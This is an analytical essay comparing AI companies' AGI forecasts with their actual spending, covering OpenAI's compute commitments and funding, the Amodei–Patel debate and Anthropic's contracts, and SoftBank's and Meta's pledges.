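Term sheets and letters of intent outline deals that the parties have not yet completed. The four cloud contracts, with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, add up to $610 billion. The remaining $540 billion is for chips, and most of it depended on such outlines with Broadcom and Nvidia. The companies had announced those chip deals in gigawatts, so the dollar amounts are estimates. Altman's total was $250 billion higher than Tunguz's.

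OpenAI's accounts support the lower number. The company had about $665 billion in purchase commitments at the end of March 2026, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). That is close to the total for the four cloud contracts, although it may include later deals. AIStockWire's ledger had reached $730.4 billion by the autumn. Roughly half of the $1.4 trillion was therefore in binding contracts, and the rest was planned spending that Altman called a commitment.

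Nvidia's part of the plans shrank the most. In a letter of intent in September 2025, it proposed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI brought at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems into use. Spread evenly, that would have been up to $10 billion per gigawatt. In February 2026, Huang denied that the $100 billion had ever been a commitment, and Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a larger funding round.

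The smaller sum may still have been the better deal for OpenAI in the short run. Abilene had only about 0.2 gigawatts of computing equipment running that February, so Nvidia would probably have owed nothing yet under the letter's schedule.

### Was the $600 billion target a cut?

People took OpenAI's February 2026 target of about $600 billion by 2030 as a retreat from $1.4 trillion. The $856 billion in the July presentation, which OpenAI had prepared for a computing deal, covered compute and infrastructure for 2026 to 2030. The totals cover different periods, so they are easier to compare by the year:

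| Figure | Period | Average per year | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion (January 2025) | Four years | $125 billion | Announced plan, later partly under contract |
| $1.4 trillion (November 2025) | Eight years | $175 billion | About half in binding contracts |
| $600 billion (February 2026) | To 2030 | $120 billion | Target |
| $856 billion (July 2026) | 2026–2030 | $171 billion | Forecast, largely backed by contracts |

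The February average assumes the target covers the five years from 2026 to 2030. If the target stops at the start of 2030, the average is $150 billion.

These averages, on which OpenAI cut its planned yearly spending by almost a third in February and restored nearly all of it in July, are misleading because most of its data centers are unbuilt and spending would probably rise as they are completed. Tunguz assumed, for example, that payments to Oracle would start at $25 billion in 2027 and then run at $60 billion a year. If spending under the whole $1.4 trillion plan rose by the same amount each year, from $39 billion in 2026 to $311 billion in 2033, the first five years would total $583 billion, close to the $600 billion target announced in February. OpenAI could therefore have announced that target without cancelling anything, by leaving out the last three years, which are the most expensive.

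If spending was to rise in that way, the July figure was a real increase of nearly half. If OpenAI had instead planned to spend $175 billion every year, the first five years would have cost $875 billion, and in July it merely returned to its original plan. Either way, in July OpenAI planned to spend at least about as much by 2030 as it had planned in November 2025.

Some of the change may come from a difference in definition. Stan pointed out that OpenAI had described the February figure as compute and the July figure as computing power and infrastructure. The audiences also differed. In February OpenAI was addressing investors, some of whom worried that it was overspending. The July presentation was for a computing deal, and a supplier deciding whether to build for OpenAI would welcome a customer with large needs.

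The $856 billion is also more than OpenAI is bound to pay by 2030. The contracts in AIStockWire's ledger total $126 billion less than the forecast, even though some of them run past that year.

OpenAI expects revenue from customers to cover most of its spending. It forecast revenue of about $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030. If revenue grew at a constant rate between those years, about 77 percent a year, it would total roughly $760 billion over the five years. That is nearly three times the projected cash burn of $278 billion, which would have to come from investors, lenders or existing cash.

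That growth is possible, since revenue nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026 on OpenAI's forecast, but few companies have sustained similar growth from such a large base. If revenue in 2030 were only $175 billion, the same calculation gives total revenue of about $462 billion over the five years. If costs stayed the same, cash burn would more than double, to about $576 billion.

### What investors have put in

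OpenAI raised far more in 2026 than it had ever spent in a year. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), Amazon agreed in February to invest $50 billion, and SoftBank and Nvidia $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. SoftBank had to finance its own share. Other investors brought the round to $122 billion in March, for a valuation of $852 billion including the new money.

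Amazon and Nvidia accounted for about two-thirds of the round, and both sell OpenAI capacity or chips. They can expect to earn back some of their investment through those sales, so it is weaker evidence of faith in AGI than the same sum from a pension fund would be. Large investors may also pay in installments, so a company may have received less cash than the size of its round.

OpenAI found a second funding round harder. In September it wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). On November 6 investors wired it $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion more might follow. Six days later the total had reached $15 billion, according to 24/7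 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That was half the minimum OpenAI had sought, at a price about a tenth lower than it wanted but still almost 50 percent above March's valuation.

The two rounds total $137 billion, about a fifth of OpenAI's purchase commitments as of March and about half of the cash it expects to burn by the end of 2030.

OpenAI's past spending was much smaller. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion. About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development and almost $6 billion to sales and marketing. OpenAI's July forecast for compute and infrastructure alone averages five times its total 2025 spending.

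The $19 billion is the closest public figure to what OpenAI spent that year trying to build AGI rather than serve existing customers, though some of that research also improves products that sell today. On Amodei's odds, a company that planned to spend $20 billion on the whole contest would be acting as if the prize were worth about $190 billion. OpenAI spent nearly $20 billion in one year and plans to spend far more, so its spending is consistent with a considerably larger prize.

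### How OpenAI can promise so much and own so little

On March 31, 2026, OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million in lease liabilities. Its capital expenditure for the quarter was $46 million, less than that of the software company Salesforce. Dina called the balance sheet "suspiciously clean", given that OpenAI's $665 billion in purchase commitments did not appear on it as debt. Those commitments were more than 18 times the revenue OpenAI expected for the year.

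Accounting rules explain most of the contrast. If a company borrows $30 billion to build a data center, it records the building and chips as assets and the loan as a debt. If it instead signs a contract to buy $30 billion of cloud computing over several years, it generally records no asset or debt at signing, only a cost as the supplier delivers the service. Under American rules, a lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet only once the tenant can use the property, so leases on unfinished data centers are missing too.

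At Abilene the money therefore moves in this order:

1. Crusoe arranges the construction of the buildings, together with their power and cooling.
2. Oracle buys the chips, installs them and carries them on its own balance sheet.
3. OpenAI uses the finished capacity and pays Oracle for it over several years.
4. Oracle uses that income to recover the cost of the chips and to pay for its space.

Oracle and Crusoe have to raise cash years before OpenAI does, and their lenders' willingness to supply it limits how fast OpenAI can grow. OpenAI relies on similar arrangements with Microsoft, Amazon and others, so its low capital expenditure is poor evidence that it doubts its forecasts. A company with no faith in AGI would have little reason to sign contracts for $665 billion of computing capacity, unless it expected ordinary demand for chatbots and coding tools to use that capacity or thought it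 could get out of the contracts cheaply.

OpenAI's suppliers bear part of the risk. If OpenAI cannot pay, Oracle can rent the chips to someone else, but possibly at a much lower price. OpenAI's shareholders can lose their investment, but the company cannot pay out more than it has, however large its contracts. The $665 billion therefore overstates what OpenAI itself has at stake, and it is as much evidence of Oracle's and Microsoft's confidence in OpenAI as of OpenAI's confidence in AGI.

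The same arrangements may help explain why projected cash burn fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July while planned compute spending stayed high. Stan suggested that partners were financing much of the construction. Partner financing mostly delays OpenAI's payments, since suppliers expect to recover their costs and make a profit. If a partner pays for a data center that opens in 2030, most of OpenAI's payments for it will come after the forecast ends that year.

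### The postponed stock market listing

Going public would give OpenAI another way to raise money and force it to publish the main terms of its contracts. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company had started the process by filing confidentially with regulators. By late June 2026, it was considering a delay until 2027 because Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation, according to Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026).

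Altman gave a different reason in September. He ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public because OpenAI had work to do on safety and on cooperation with governments and the rest of the industry (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) noted that market conditions were not the cause. The safety explanation is plausible, since OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that month. The valuation may also have mattered, though OpenAI passed $1 trillion in November's private round and still planned to wait until 2027.

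The delay leaves OpenAI dependent on private investors for longer. Its projected cash burn averages $56 billion a year, so the $137 billion from 2026 would last about two and a half years if OpenAI received all of it and spent it at that rate. The delay also keeps the contracts' cancellation terms out of public view. If the cancellation fees are low, much of the $665 billion is closer to planned spending than to a binding commitment.

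## If Anthropic expects a "country of geniuses", why did it not buy far more compute?

Anthropic's stock market listing made public the kind of contract terms that OpenAI has so far kept private, so outsiders can compare what Dario Amodei said in February 2026 about how much compute to buy with what Anthropic bought over the next nine months.

### What Amodei forecast

The phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" comes from Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". It describes AI more capable than AGI needs to be. Such AI can use any interface a person would use for digital work, equals or surpasses Nobel Prize winners in intellect, and can interact with the physical world. It is called a "country" because one data center could run a great many copies of it.

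Amodei's hunch in the essay was that such AI would arrive in 2026 or perhaps 2027. By February 2026, he put the chance of it arriving within one to three years at about even, and within ten years at at least 95 percent. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel that his remaining doubts were about disasters such as an invasion of Taiwan, and about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars.

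He also described the slowest scenario he found plausible for his forecast of trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. In that scenario, the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions.

These forecasts don't quite fit together. If there is only a 50% chance that the "country of geniuses" arrives by early 2029, the chance that it brings in trillions in revenue before 2030 can't be much higher. Yet Amodei found it hard to see how there wouldn't be trillions in revenue by then, which suggests a chance closer to 90%. Less capable AI might account for some of the difference, since he also thinks existing methods are enough to generate trillions. Still, a company that budgets on a 50% chance will buy much less compute than one that budgets on 90%.

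### The argument with Patel

Two months before the interview, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic was buying compute more responsibly than its competitors. Patel could not reconcile this with the forecast. He argued that AI able to do everything a Nobel Prize winner does would have a market worth trillions, so a company expecting it soon should want the biggest data center it could get.

Amodei replied that the technology might be ready well before the revenue arrived. He thought this diffusion lag could last one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would be that long. If AI found a cure for every disease, companies would still have to manufacture the drugs and get them approved. Ordinary business customers can adopt AI faster than that, but a large company still has to put a new AI tool through legal and security reviews before thousands of employees can use it.

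Anthropic has to reserve data centers a year or two ahead. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion total. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He said the company would also fail if growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

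Patel answered that he would buy $5 trillion of compute to run an actual country of geniuses. He said that if established companies were slow to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei said that the world couldn't produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027, and that a company that ordered that much would go bankrupt if the geniuses came in mid-2028 instead. Patel said that even the slow end of Amodei's timeline seemed to justify that much by 2029. Amodei answered with his estimate for the whole industry. His only comment on Anthropic was that Patel's guess, which included about $100 billion a year of compute by 2027 or 2028, was too small.

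Patel then asked why Anthropic had told investors it would become profitable in 2028, when it should have the most reason to reinvest. Amodei said that profit in this industry mostly reflects errors in predicting demand. In his simplified example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion, and half to train new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If demand exceeds the company's forecast, customers use some of the compute meant for research and profit rises. If demand falls short, researchers get the spare compute and the company may lose money.

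Patel asked whether Anthropic was therefore "systematically underinvesting in compute". Amodei denied it and argued that extra research compute has diminishing returns. In his example, raising research from 50 to 70 percent of the total would cost another $20 billion and produce a model only about 1.4 times as large.

Patel eventually accepted that Amodei's caution made sense, but only for someone with a different forecast. He told Amodei that it was compatible with believing AI was about ten years from generating trillions of dollars of value, and Amodei replied, "That's just not my view."

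### Would being a year late mean bankruptcy?

Amodei's bankruptcy claim depends on how large the shortfall would be and whether anyone would cover it. If Anthropic had ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to start at the end of 2027, his scenarios would work out as follows:

| Scenario | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Yearly shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
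| Revenue falls slightly short | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Growth slows to fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold growth comes a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

These shortfalls count only the cost of compute, so the real ones would be larger.

A company can survive for years while spending more than it earns. OpenAI did so in 2025, and Zinner found that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025. Investors covered these losses because the amounts were small by the standards of capital markets. A company whose revenue had grown from $10 billion to $800 billion in two years could probably borrow a good deal against future growth, so Amodei overstated the danger in that case. But $200 billion is far more than Anthropic raised in its record share sale.

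A one-year delay would be much worse. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 would have covered a $900 billion yearly shortfall for less than two months. It could have tried to rent out its spare capacity, but if the whole industry's revenue were late, few companies would want it. A lender who fully believed the forecast might cover the gap, but no company has ever raised anything like $900 billion. Amodei's reply is therefore a good reason not to buy $1 trillion a year of compute, but a weaker reason not to buy, say, twice as much as Anthropic did.

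### How much capacity to buy before demand is known

Operations researchers call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let c be the cost of a unit of compute and p the revenue it supports if customers need it. The company pays c whether or not customers need the unit, so one more unit is worth buying if p, multiplied by the chance that they will need it, is greater than c. The company should therefore keep buying until that chance falls to c/p. At that point, the probability that it has enough compute to meet demand is (p − c)/p.

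In Amodei's example, $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue, so c is $1 and p is $1.50. A unit is worth buying only if customers are at least two-thirds likely to need it. The company should therefore buy enough to meet the 33rd percentile of demand, the level that demand has a one-in-three chance of falling below.

This supports Amodei more than Patel. A company that gives the boom in demand only a 50/50 chance should not buy compute for it at these margins, even if it doesn't fear bankruptcy.

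The rule so far counts only the profit lost on a missed sale. If customers who cannot get Claude switch to a rival and stay there, Anthropic loses more than that. If this extra loss is L for each missing unit of compute, the percentile becomes (p − c + L)/(p + L). If L is $3, twice the revenue the missing unit would have brought in, Anthropic should buy enough compute for about the 78th percentile of demand. It should then buy any unit with at least a 22 percent chance of being needed, including units needed only in a boom that has a 50 percent chance of happening.

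Other assumptions also change the answer:

| Assumption, per $1 of compute | Buy up to |
|---|---|
| Supports $1.50 of revenue, worth nothing if idle | 33rd percentile |
| Supports $1.50 of revenue, worth 50 cents to researchers if idle | 50th percentile |
| Supports $3 of revenue, because the extra compute only serves customers | 67th percentile |
| Supports $1.50 of revenue, and a shortage costs another $3 | 78th percentile |

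The $3 of revenue also comes from Amodei's example, in which $50 billion of compute serves customers and brings in all $150 billion of revenue. The $3 figure applies if the company has already bought all the research compute it wants.

Patel and Amodei therefore disagreed partly about L. Patel's point about a competitor buying a trillion dollars of compute was an argument that L is large. Amodei expects three or four AI companies to survive, as in cloud computing, with models that differ enough for all of them to make money. In that market, L would be fairly small.

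He also gave a reason L might grow. He estimated that AI coding tools were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier, and compared the effect to a gathering snowball. If better AI helps a company build its next model sooner, losing customers now could also leave it with weaker models later.

### What planning for the 10th percentile implies

Amodei had already described Anthropic's policy at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* quotes him as wanting to buy an amount of compute that "we think we can pay for" even in a 10th-percentile scenario.

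Suppose first that he meant Anthropic buys only enough compute for the 10th percentile of demand, rejecting any unit with less than a 90 percent chance of being needed. With c at $1 and p at $1.50, the formula gives this answer only if L is about −$0.39, which would mean Anthropic benefits from turning customers away. That makes no sense, so the fear of ruin must explain the difference.

A company that stops at the 10th percentile must be treating an idle unit of compute as nine times as costly as a missing one. If L is zero, a missing unit costs 50 cents in lost profit, so an idle unit must cost $4.50, although the company paid $1 for it. If L is $3, a missing unit costs $3.50, so an idle unit must cost $31.50.

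These costs are easier to judge as a risk of bankruptcy. Anthropic was valued at $183 billion at the time, according to Fortune (2025). If L is zero, buying only for the 10th percentile makes sense if each further $1 billion of compute raises the chance of bankruptcy by about 0.2 percentage points, which is plausible for a company with a run rate of about $10 billion. If L is $3, each further $1 billion would have to raise the chance by about 1.7 points, so $10 billion would raise it by 17 points. A company that buys only for the 10th percentile must think either that falling behind its rivals would cost it little or that it is very close to bankruptcy.

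But Amodei talked about whether Anthropic could pay for its compute, which is a looser limit. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports that he didn't know whether revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026. Suppose that $20 billion was his 10th percentile and $50 billion his 90th, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If revenue were only $20 billion, Anthropic could spend at most that much on compute. At $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute, that would support $30 billion of sales, which is about the 44th percentile of demand.

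If a quarter of revenue had to go to staff and other costs, the figure would fall to about the 17th percentile. If Anthropic could also draw on $10 billion of savings, the figure would rise to about the 68th. A company can therefore buy more compute than the basic rule recommends and still be able to pay its bills in a bad year. The 10th-percentile remark shows that Amodei took the risk of ruin seriously, but not that Anthropic bought too little compute.

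Another remark from the summit does suggest caution about demand itself. *Anthropic CEO weighs in on AI bubble talk and risk-taking among competitors* quotes Amodei as saying of the range from $20 billion to $50 billion, "I plan for the lower side of it".

### Revenue outran the plan

Revenue grew much faster than that range allowed. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Anthropic published the S-1, its prospectus, on October 26 and added its third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion.

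| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | About $2.3 billion | About $0.50 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $1.82 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The 2026 compute costs come from Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, and the 2025 cost is an estimate based on Zinner's ratio.

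The third quarter's revenue amounts to about $68 billion a year. Anthropic told investors in 2025 that its run rate could reach $70 billion by 2028, according to Fortune, so it got there about two years early. Revenue in the third quarter was 47 percent higher than in the second. If it grew as much again in the fourth, it would be running at about $100 billion a year, which is the tenfold growth Amodei talked about in February but declined to bet on.

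On the bell curve described above, $68 billion a year is around the 98th percentile. Even with L at $3, Anthropic would have followed the rule by buying only enough compute for about $42 billion in revenue. Anthropic therefore ran short mainly because Amodei expected too little revenue, and a bolder buying rule would not have prevented the shortage. The middle of his range was only about three times the run rate of late 2025, a modest forecast given that he publicly expected a country of geniuses within a few years.

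Running short of compute was expensive but not disastrous. In the third quarter Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill. It said this compute cost "significantly more" than capacity it had reserved years ahead. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed on the short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would still have made a profit.

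Anthropic made this loss partly because it underestimated demand and served the extra customers with expensive compute instead of turning them away. In February, Amodei had said that losses come from overestimating demand.

The rule also changes if the company can buy compute at short notice, because reserving a unit now saves it from paying the higher short-term price later. If short-term compute costs twice as much, the company should reserve enough for the 50th percentile of demand. If it costs 50 percent more, the company should reserve enough for the 33rd. Reserving only enough for the 10th percentile would make sense if the premium were about 11 percent, and "significantly more" sounds larger than that. Short-term compute may also run out when every lab wants it at once.

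### When Anthropic signed its contracts

Anthropic signed most of its largest contracts after Amodei's interview with Patel. Sean gives the dates and minimum payments for the three big cloud companies, and Forlini gives the other two amounts:

| Supplier | Signed | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Google | March 2026, later amended | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
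| Amazon | April 2026 | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 |
| Data center partners | From about the end of September 2026 | $125.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases |

These add up to about $522 billion, and only Microsoft's $44.9 billion dates from before the interview. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay them the difference. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft fails to deliver the capacity.

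The leases in the last row are part of a new program, Anthropic Direct. Partners provide the land, power and buildings and run the data centers, while Anthropic takes more direct control of the computing equipment. The program is a large change for Anthropic, whose capital expenditure Tully found was only $482 million in the first half of 2026.

When Anthropic signed with Google and Amazon, its revenue was already rising sharply, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion. One of the investors, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, said at the time that the company had "significantly expanded" its compute capacity in recent weeks, including up to five gigawatts from Amazon.

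### Why the press gave different totals

The $900.9 billion of obligations that EconoTimes reported in November is far above two totals from late October, Forlini's $542–567 billion and Tully's $630 billion. All three rest on Anthropic's own filings but count different things:

- **$542–567 billion** is $417 billion of compute contracts plus an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity that Anthropic will use between 2028 and 2031. It excludes the $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic Direct.
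- **$630 billion** covers seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment leases, including the roughly $441 billion that Anthropic cannot cancel.
- **$900.9 billion** covers all purchase and lease obligations with a fixed amount, including contracts signed after September 30. It excludes the $125–150 billion, which Sean identifies as additional Google computing capacity.

Removing the Google estimate from the lowest figure leaves $417 billion, and adding the $125.2 billion of rent brings the total to $542 billion. The highest figure is about $359 billion more, presumably because it includes other leases, especially on unfinished data centers, and contracts that the $417 billion figure did not include.

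Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed their contracts with Anthropic in 2026, so the $417 billion is probably not the total as of December 31, 2025, the date Forlini gives. That date is more likely the end of an accounting period that Anthropic used as a reference point in the filing. The date matters because, if it were right, Anthropic would have made most of its commitments before the interview and before the surge in revenue.

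Kahn's figure of $475 billion for cloud services is consistent with the individual contracts. It includes $389.9 billion for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which equals the sum of the four amounts above if Google's is taken as the $114.5 billion stated in October.

### Did Anthropic's buying move toward the forecast?

Anthropic can now afford mistakes that it could not have afforded in February. Its cash and short-term investments were $122 billion in the middle of 2026 and $131.9 billion by the end of September. Its listing then raised a record $81.3 billion (Ruwitch, 2026), which rose to $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy more shares (Anthropic, 2026). The company received $91.6 billion of that, and existing shareholders received the rest. Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale. Before fees,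 the two sales would bring Anthropic's reserves to about $250 billion.

With that much money, a year's delay would no longer bankrupt Anthropic. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, it would take in about $288 billion. Together with its reserves, that would cover the $451.6 billion of obligations it expects by then and leave about $20 billion a year for everything else, roughly what it spends now. Anthropic would be in trouble if revenue fell, which might happen because many customers can cut their usage or leave with little notice. Kahn found that, as of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

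Amodei also seems to have changed his view of which commitments are dangerous. At the DealBook Summit he said a company could overextend itself if its deals required it to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's obligations from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. In his simplified example, a company with $117 billion of compute a year would have revenue of about $176 billion.

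Even so, Anthropic is buying for slower growth than it has had. If each dollar of compute supports $1.50 of revenue, the $70.7 billion due in the coming year would support about $106 billion. Revenue would reach that level if it grew by about 19 percent a quarter, well under half the latest rate of 47 percent. If growth stayed at the latest rate, revenue for the year would be about $194 billion, and Anthropic would again have to find a lot of compute at short notice.

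The new contracts are only modest evidence that Anthropic expects a country of geniuses. Any company whose revenue had grown twelvefold in a year would rent more computers, whatever it thought about AGI. Purchases well ahead of revenue would be stronger evidence, and the clearest example is from early 2025, when Anthropic spent twice its revenue on compute. Since then, revenue has mostly been ahead of the compute Anthropic reserved.

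Anthropic's November filing is better evidence that it takes the technical forecast seriously. Rijo reports that the company told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which is a threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic could be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. Few companies would invent this risk, although they tend to list every conceivable one in such documents.

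Anthropic's caution was therefore mostly about timing. Amodei seems to have believed that very capable AI was near but to have been much less sure when customers would pay for it, and he turned out to be too doubtful about revenue. Patel was right that the spending was also consistent with expecting the trillions in ten years. But the revenue in 2026 would have surprised someone with that view, and Anthropic responded to it by signing contracts worth several times its previous commitments to the big cloud companies.

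On Amodei's odds, the contest benchmark was about $1 trillion of spending for a $10 trillion prize. If half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments goes to research, as in Amodei's example, that is about $450 billion. At the same ratio, and with no lag, this spending corresponds to a prize of about $4.5 trillion. The implied prize is actually lower because many of the payments are far in the future, but it will rise if Anthropic signs more contracts.

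Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to buy enough compute for the full forecast. Suppose the industry's revenue reaches $3 trillion in 2029 and Anthropic gets a third of it. At $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need about $670 billion of compute that year, nearly six times the annual average it has under contract for the period. Since data centers take one or two years to build, Anthropic could wait until 2027 or early 2028 to order most of that compute.

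## Have SoftBank, Meta and Musk's companies paid for their superintelligence pledges?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute and rely on investors when revenue falls short. SoftBank, Meta and SpaceX finance AI themselves. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, borrows money and sells other holdings. Meta spends its advertising profits. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, sold shares to the public and rents chips to other AI companies. Founders run all three companies, so each company's spending reflects one person's beliefs more directly than at most large companies.

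### SoftBank: borrowing to buy OpenAI

According to Nordot, SoftBank's founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders in June 2024 that AGI would arrive within three to five years and be one to ten times smarter than humans, and that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would follow within ten years and be 10,000 times smarter. That month he also described creating ASI as his purpose in life, according to *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024). At a conference in Riyadh in October, he gave 2035 as the date for ASI. He also predicted that generative AI would need $9 trillion of cumulative capital spending on data centers and chips, according to TelecomTalk's *Expect Artificial Super Intelligence by 2035, Says SoftBank CEO*. Reuters' *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* (2024) gave the figure as $900 trillion, which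 must be a misprint because it is about eight times the world's annual output.

Intelligence has no unit that would show whether a machine is 10,000 times smarter than a person, so outsiders can check only the dates Son gave, the earliest of which is 2027.

Investors who wanted a 15 percent return on the $9 trillion would need about $1.35 trillion a year in profit, after the cost of replacing old chips. That is a little over 1 percent of world output, which is modest for a technology that is supposed to be 10,000 times smarter than people. The spending forecast also looks reasonable so far. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites an analyst's figures for tech infrastructure spending of $404 billion in 2025, an expected $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. If spending then stayed at the 2027 level, cumulative spending would pass $9 trillion in about 2033.

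In 2026 Son predicted that AI would cost $5 trillion a year by 2040. He offered no model to support the number, according to The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*. Two years of spending at that rate would exceed his earlier estimate for the whole buildout.

When Son spoke in Riyadh, SoftBank had put only about $500 million into OpenAI. He said he was saving up for his next big move but gave no details. SoftBank has now invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13 percent, which it valued at $99.6 billion, according to Singh in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*. It has committed billions more to data centers it expects OpenAI to use, including Stargate sites.

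SoftBank's $64.6 billion investment in OpenAI is 0.7 percent of the $9 trillion that Son estimated the whole world would spend, and SoftBank never promised to pay for all of that. The investment equals about 29 percent of SoftBank's net assets (its holdings minus its debts), which the company put at about ¥33 trillion, or roughly $220 billion, at the end of September 2025. That percentage may be different now because SoftBank's debts and the value of its other holdings have changed.

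SoftBank didn't have that much spare cash, so in 2025 it sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion and shares in the phone company T-Mobile US for about $9.2 billion. It also arranged an $8.5 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing. Its shares in the chip designer Arm back a $25 billion loan facility, according to Insider Monkey's *SoftBank Is Raising $11 Billion for OpenAI*.

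SoftBank tried to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI stake in 2026, but the talks stalled. In July, Stanciuc's *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (2026) reported that SoftBank had reopened them by offering a corporate guarantee, which would require it to repay the loan itself if the shares were not worth enough. In September about 20 banks lent SoftBank $11.87 billion for two years, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). If this was the same loan, the guarantee let SoftBank borrow more than it had first asked for, which suggests that the banks trusted its other assets more than OpenAI's valuation.

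If OpenAI lost much of its value, SoftBank's net assets would shrink, lenders might demand more security, and OpenAI might need fewer of the data centers that SoftBank is building. SoftBank's shareholders seem aware of this risk. The company's shares fell as much as 13 percent in a selloff of AI stocks in mid-September (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*).

SoftBank has therefore backed Son's claims with a large sum for a company of its size. But the investment could pay off without ASI. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 13 percent stake would be worth about $160 billion, more than twice what SoftBank paid. If OpenAI lists its shares in 2027, SoftBank could sell some of its stake eight years before Son expects ASI. The investment depends on other investors staying confident in OpenAI until SoftBank sells, and it would fail if OpenAI's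 value collapsed in 2027, even if ASI arrived in 2035 as Son predicts.

### Meta: is the $600 billion on schedule?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wants to build "personal superintelligence", an assistant that helps each person pursue their own goals. In an August 2026 essay, he argued for making it available to everyone instead of concentrating AI power among a few (Mion, 2026, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). He has not committed to a date for it.

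Zuckerberg made the spending pledge at a White House dinner in September 2025. Asked by President Trump how much Meta would invest in the United States, he said at least $600 billion through 2028. A microphone later picked him up telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number Trump wanted. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, explained that the sum covered the company's whole US business, including staff as well as data centers.

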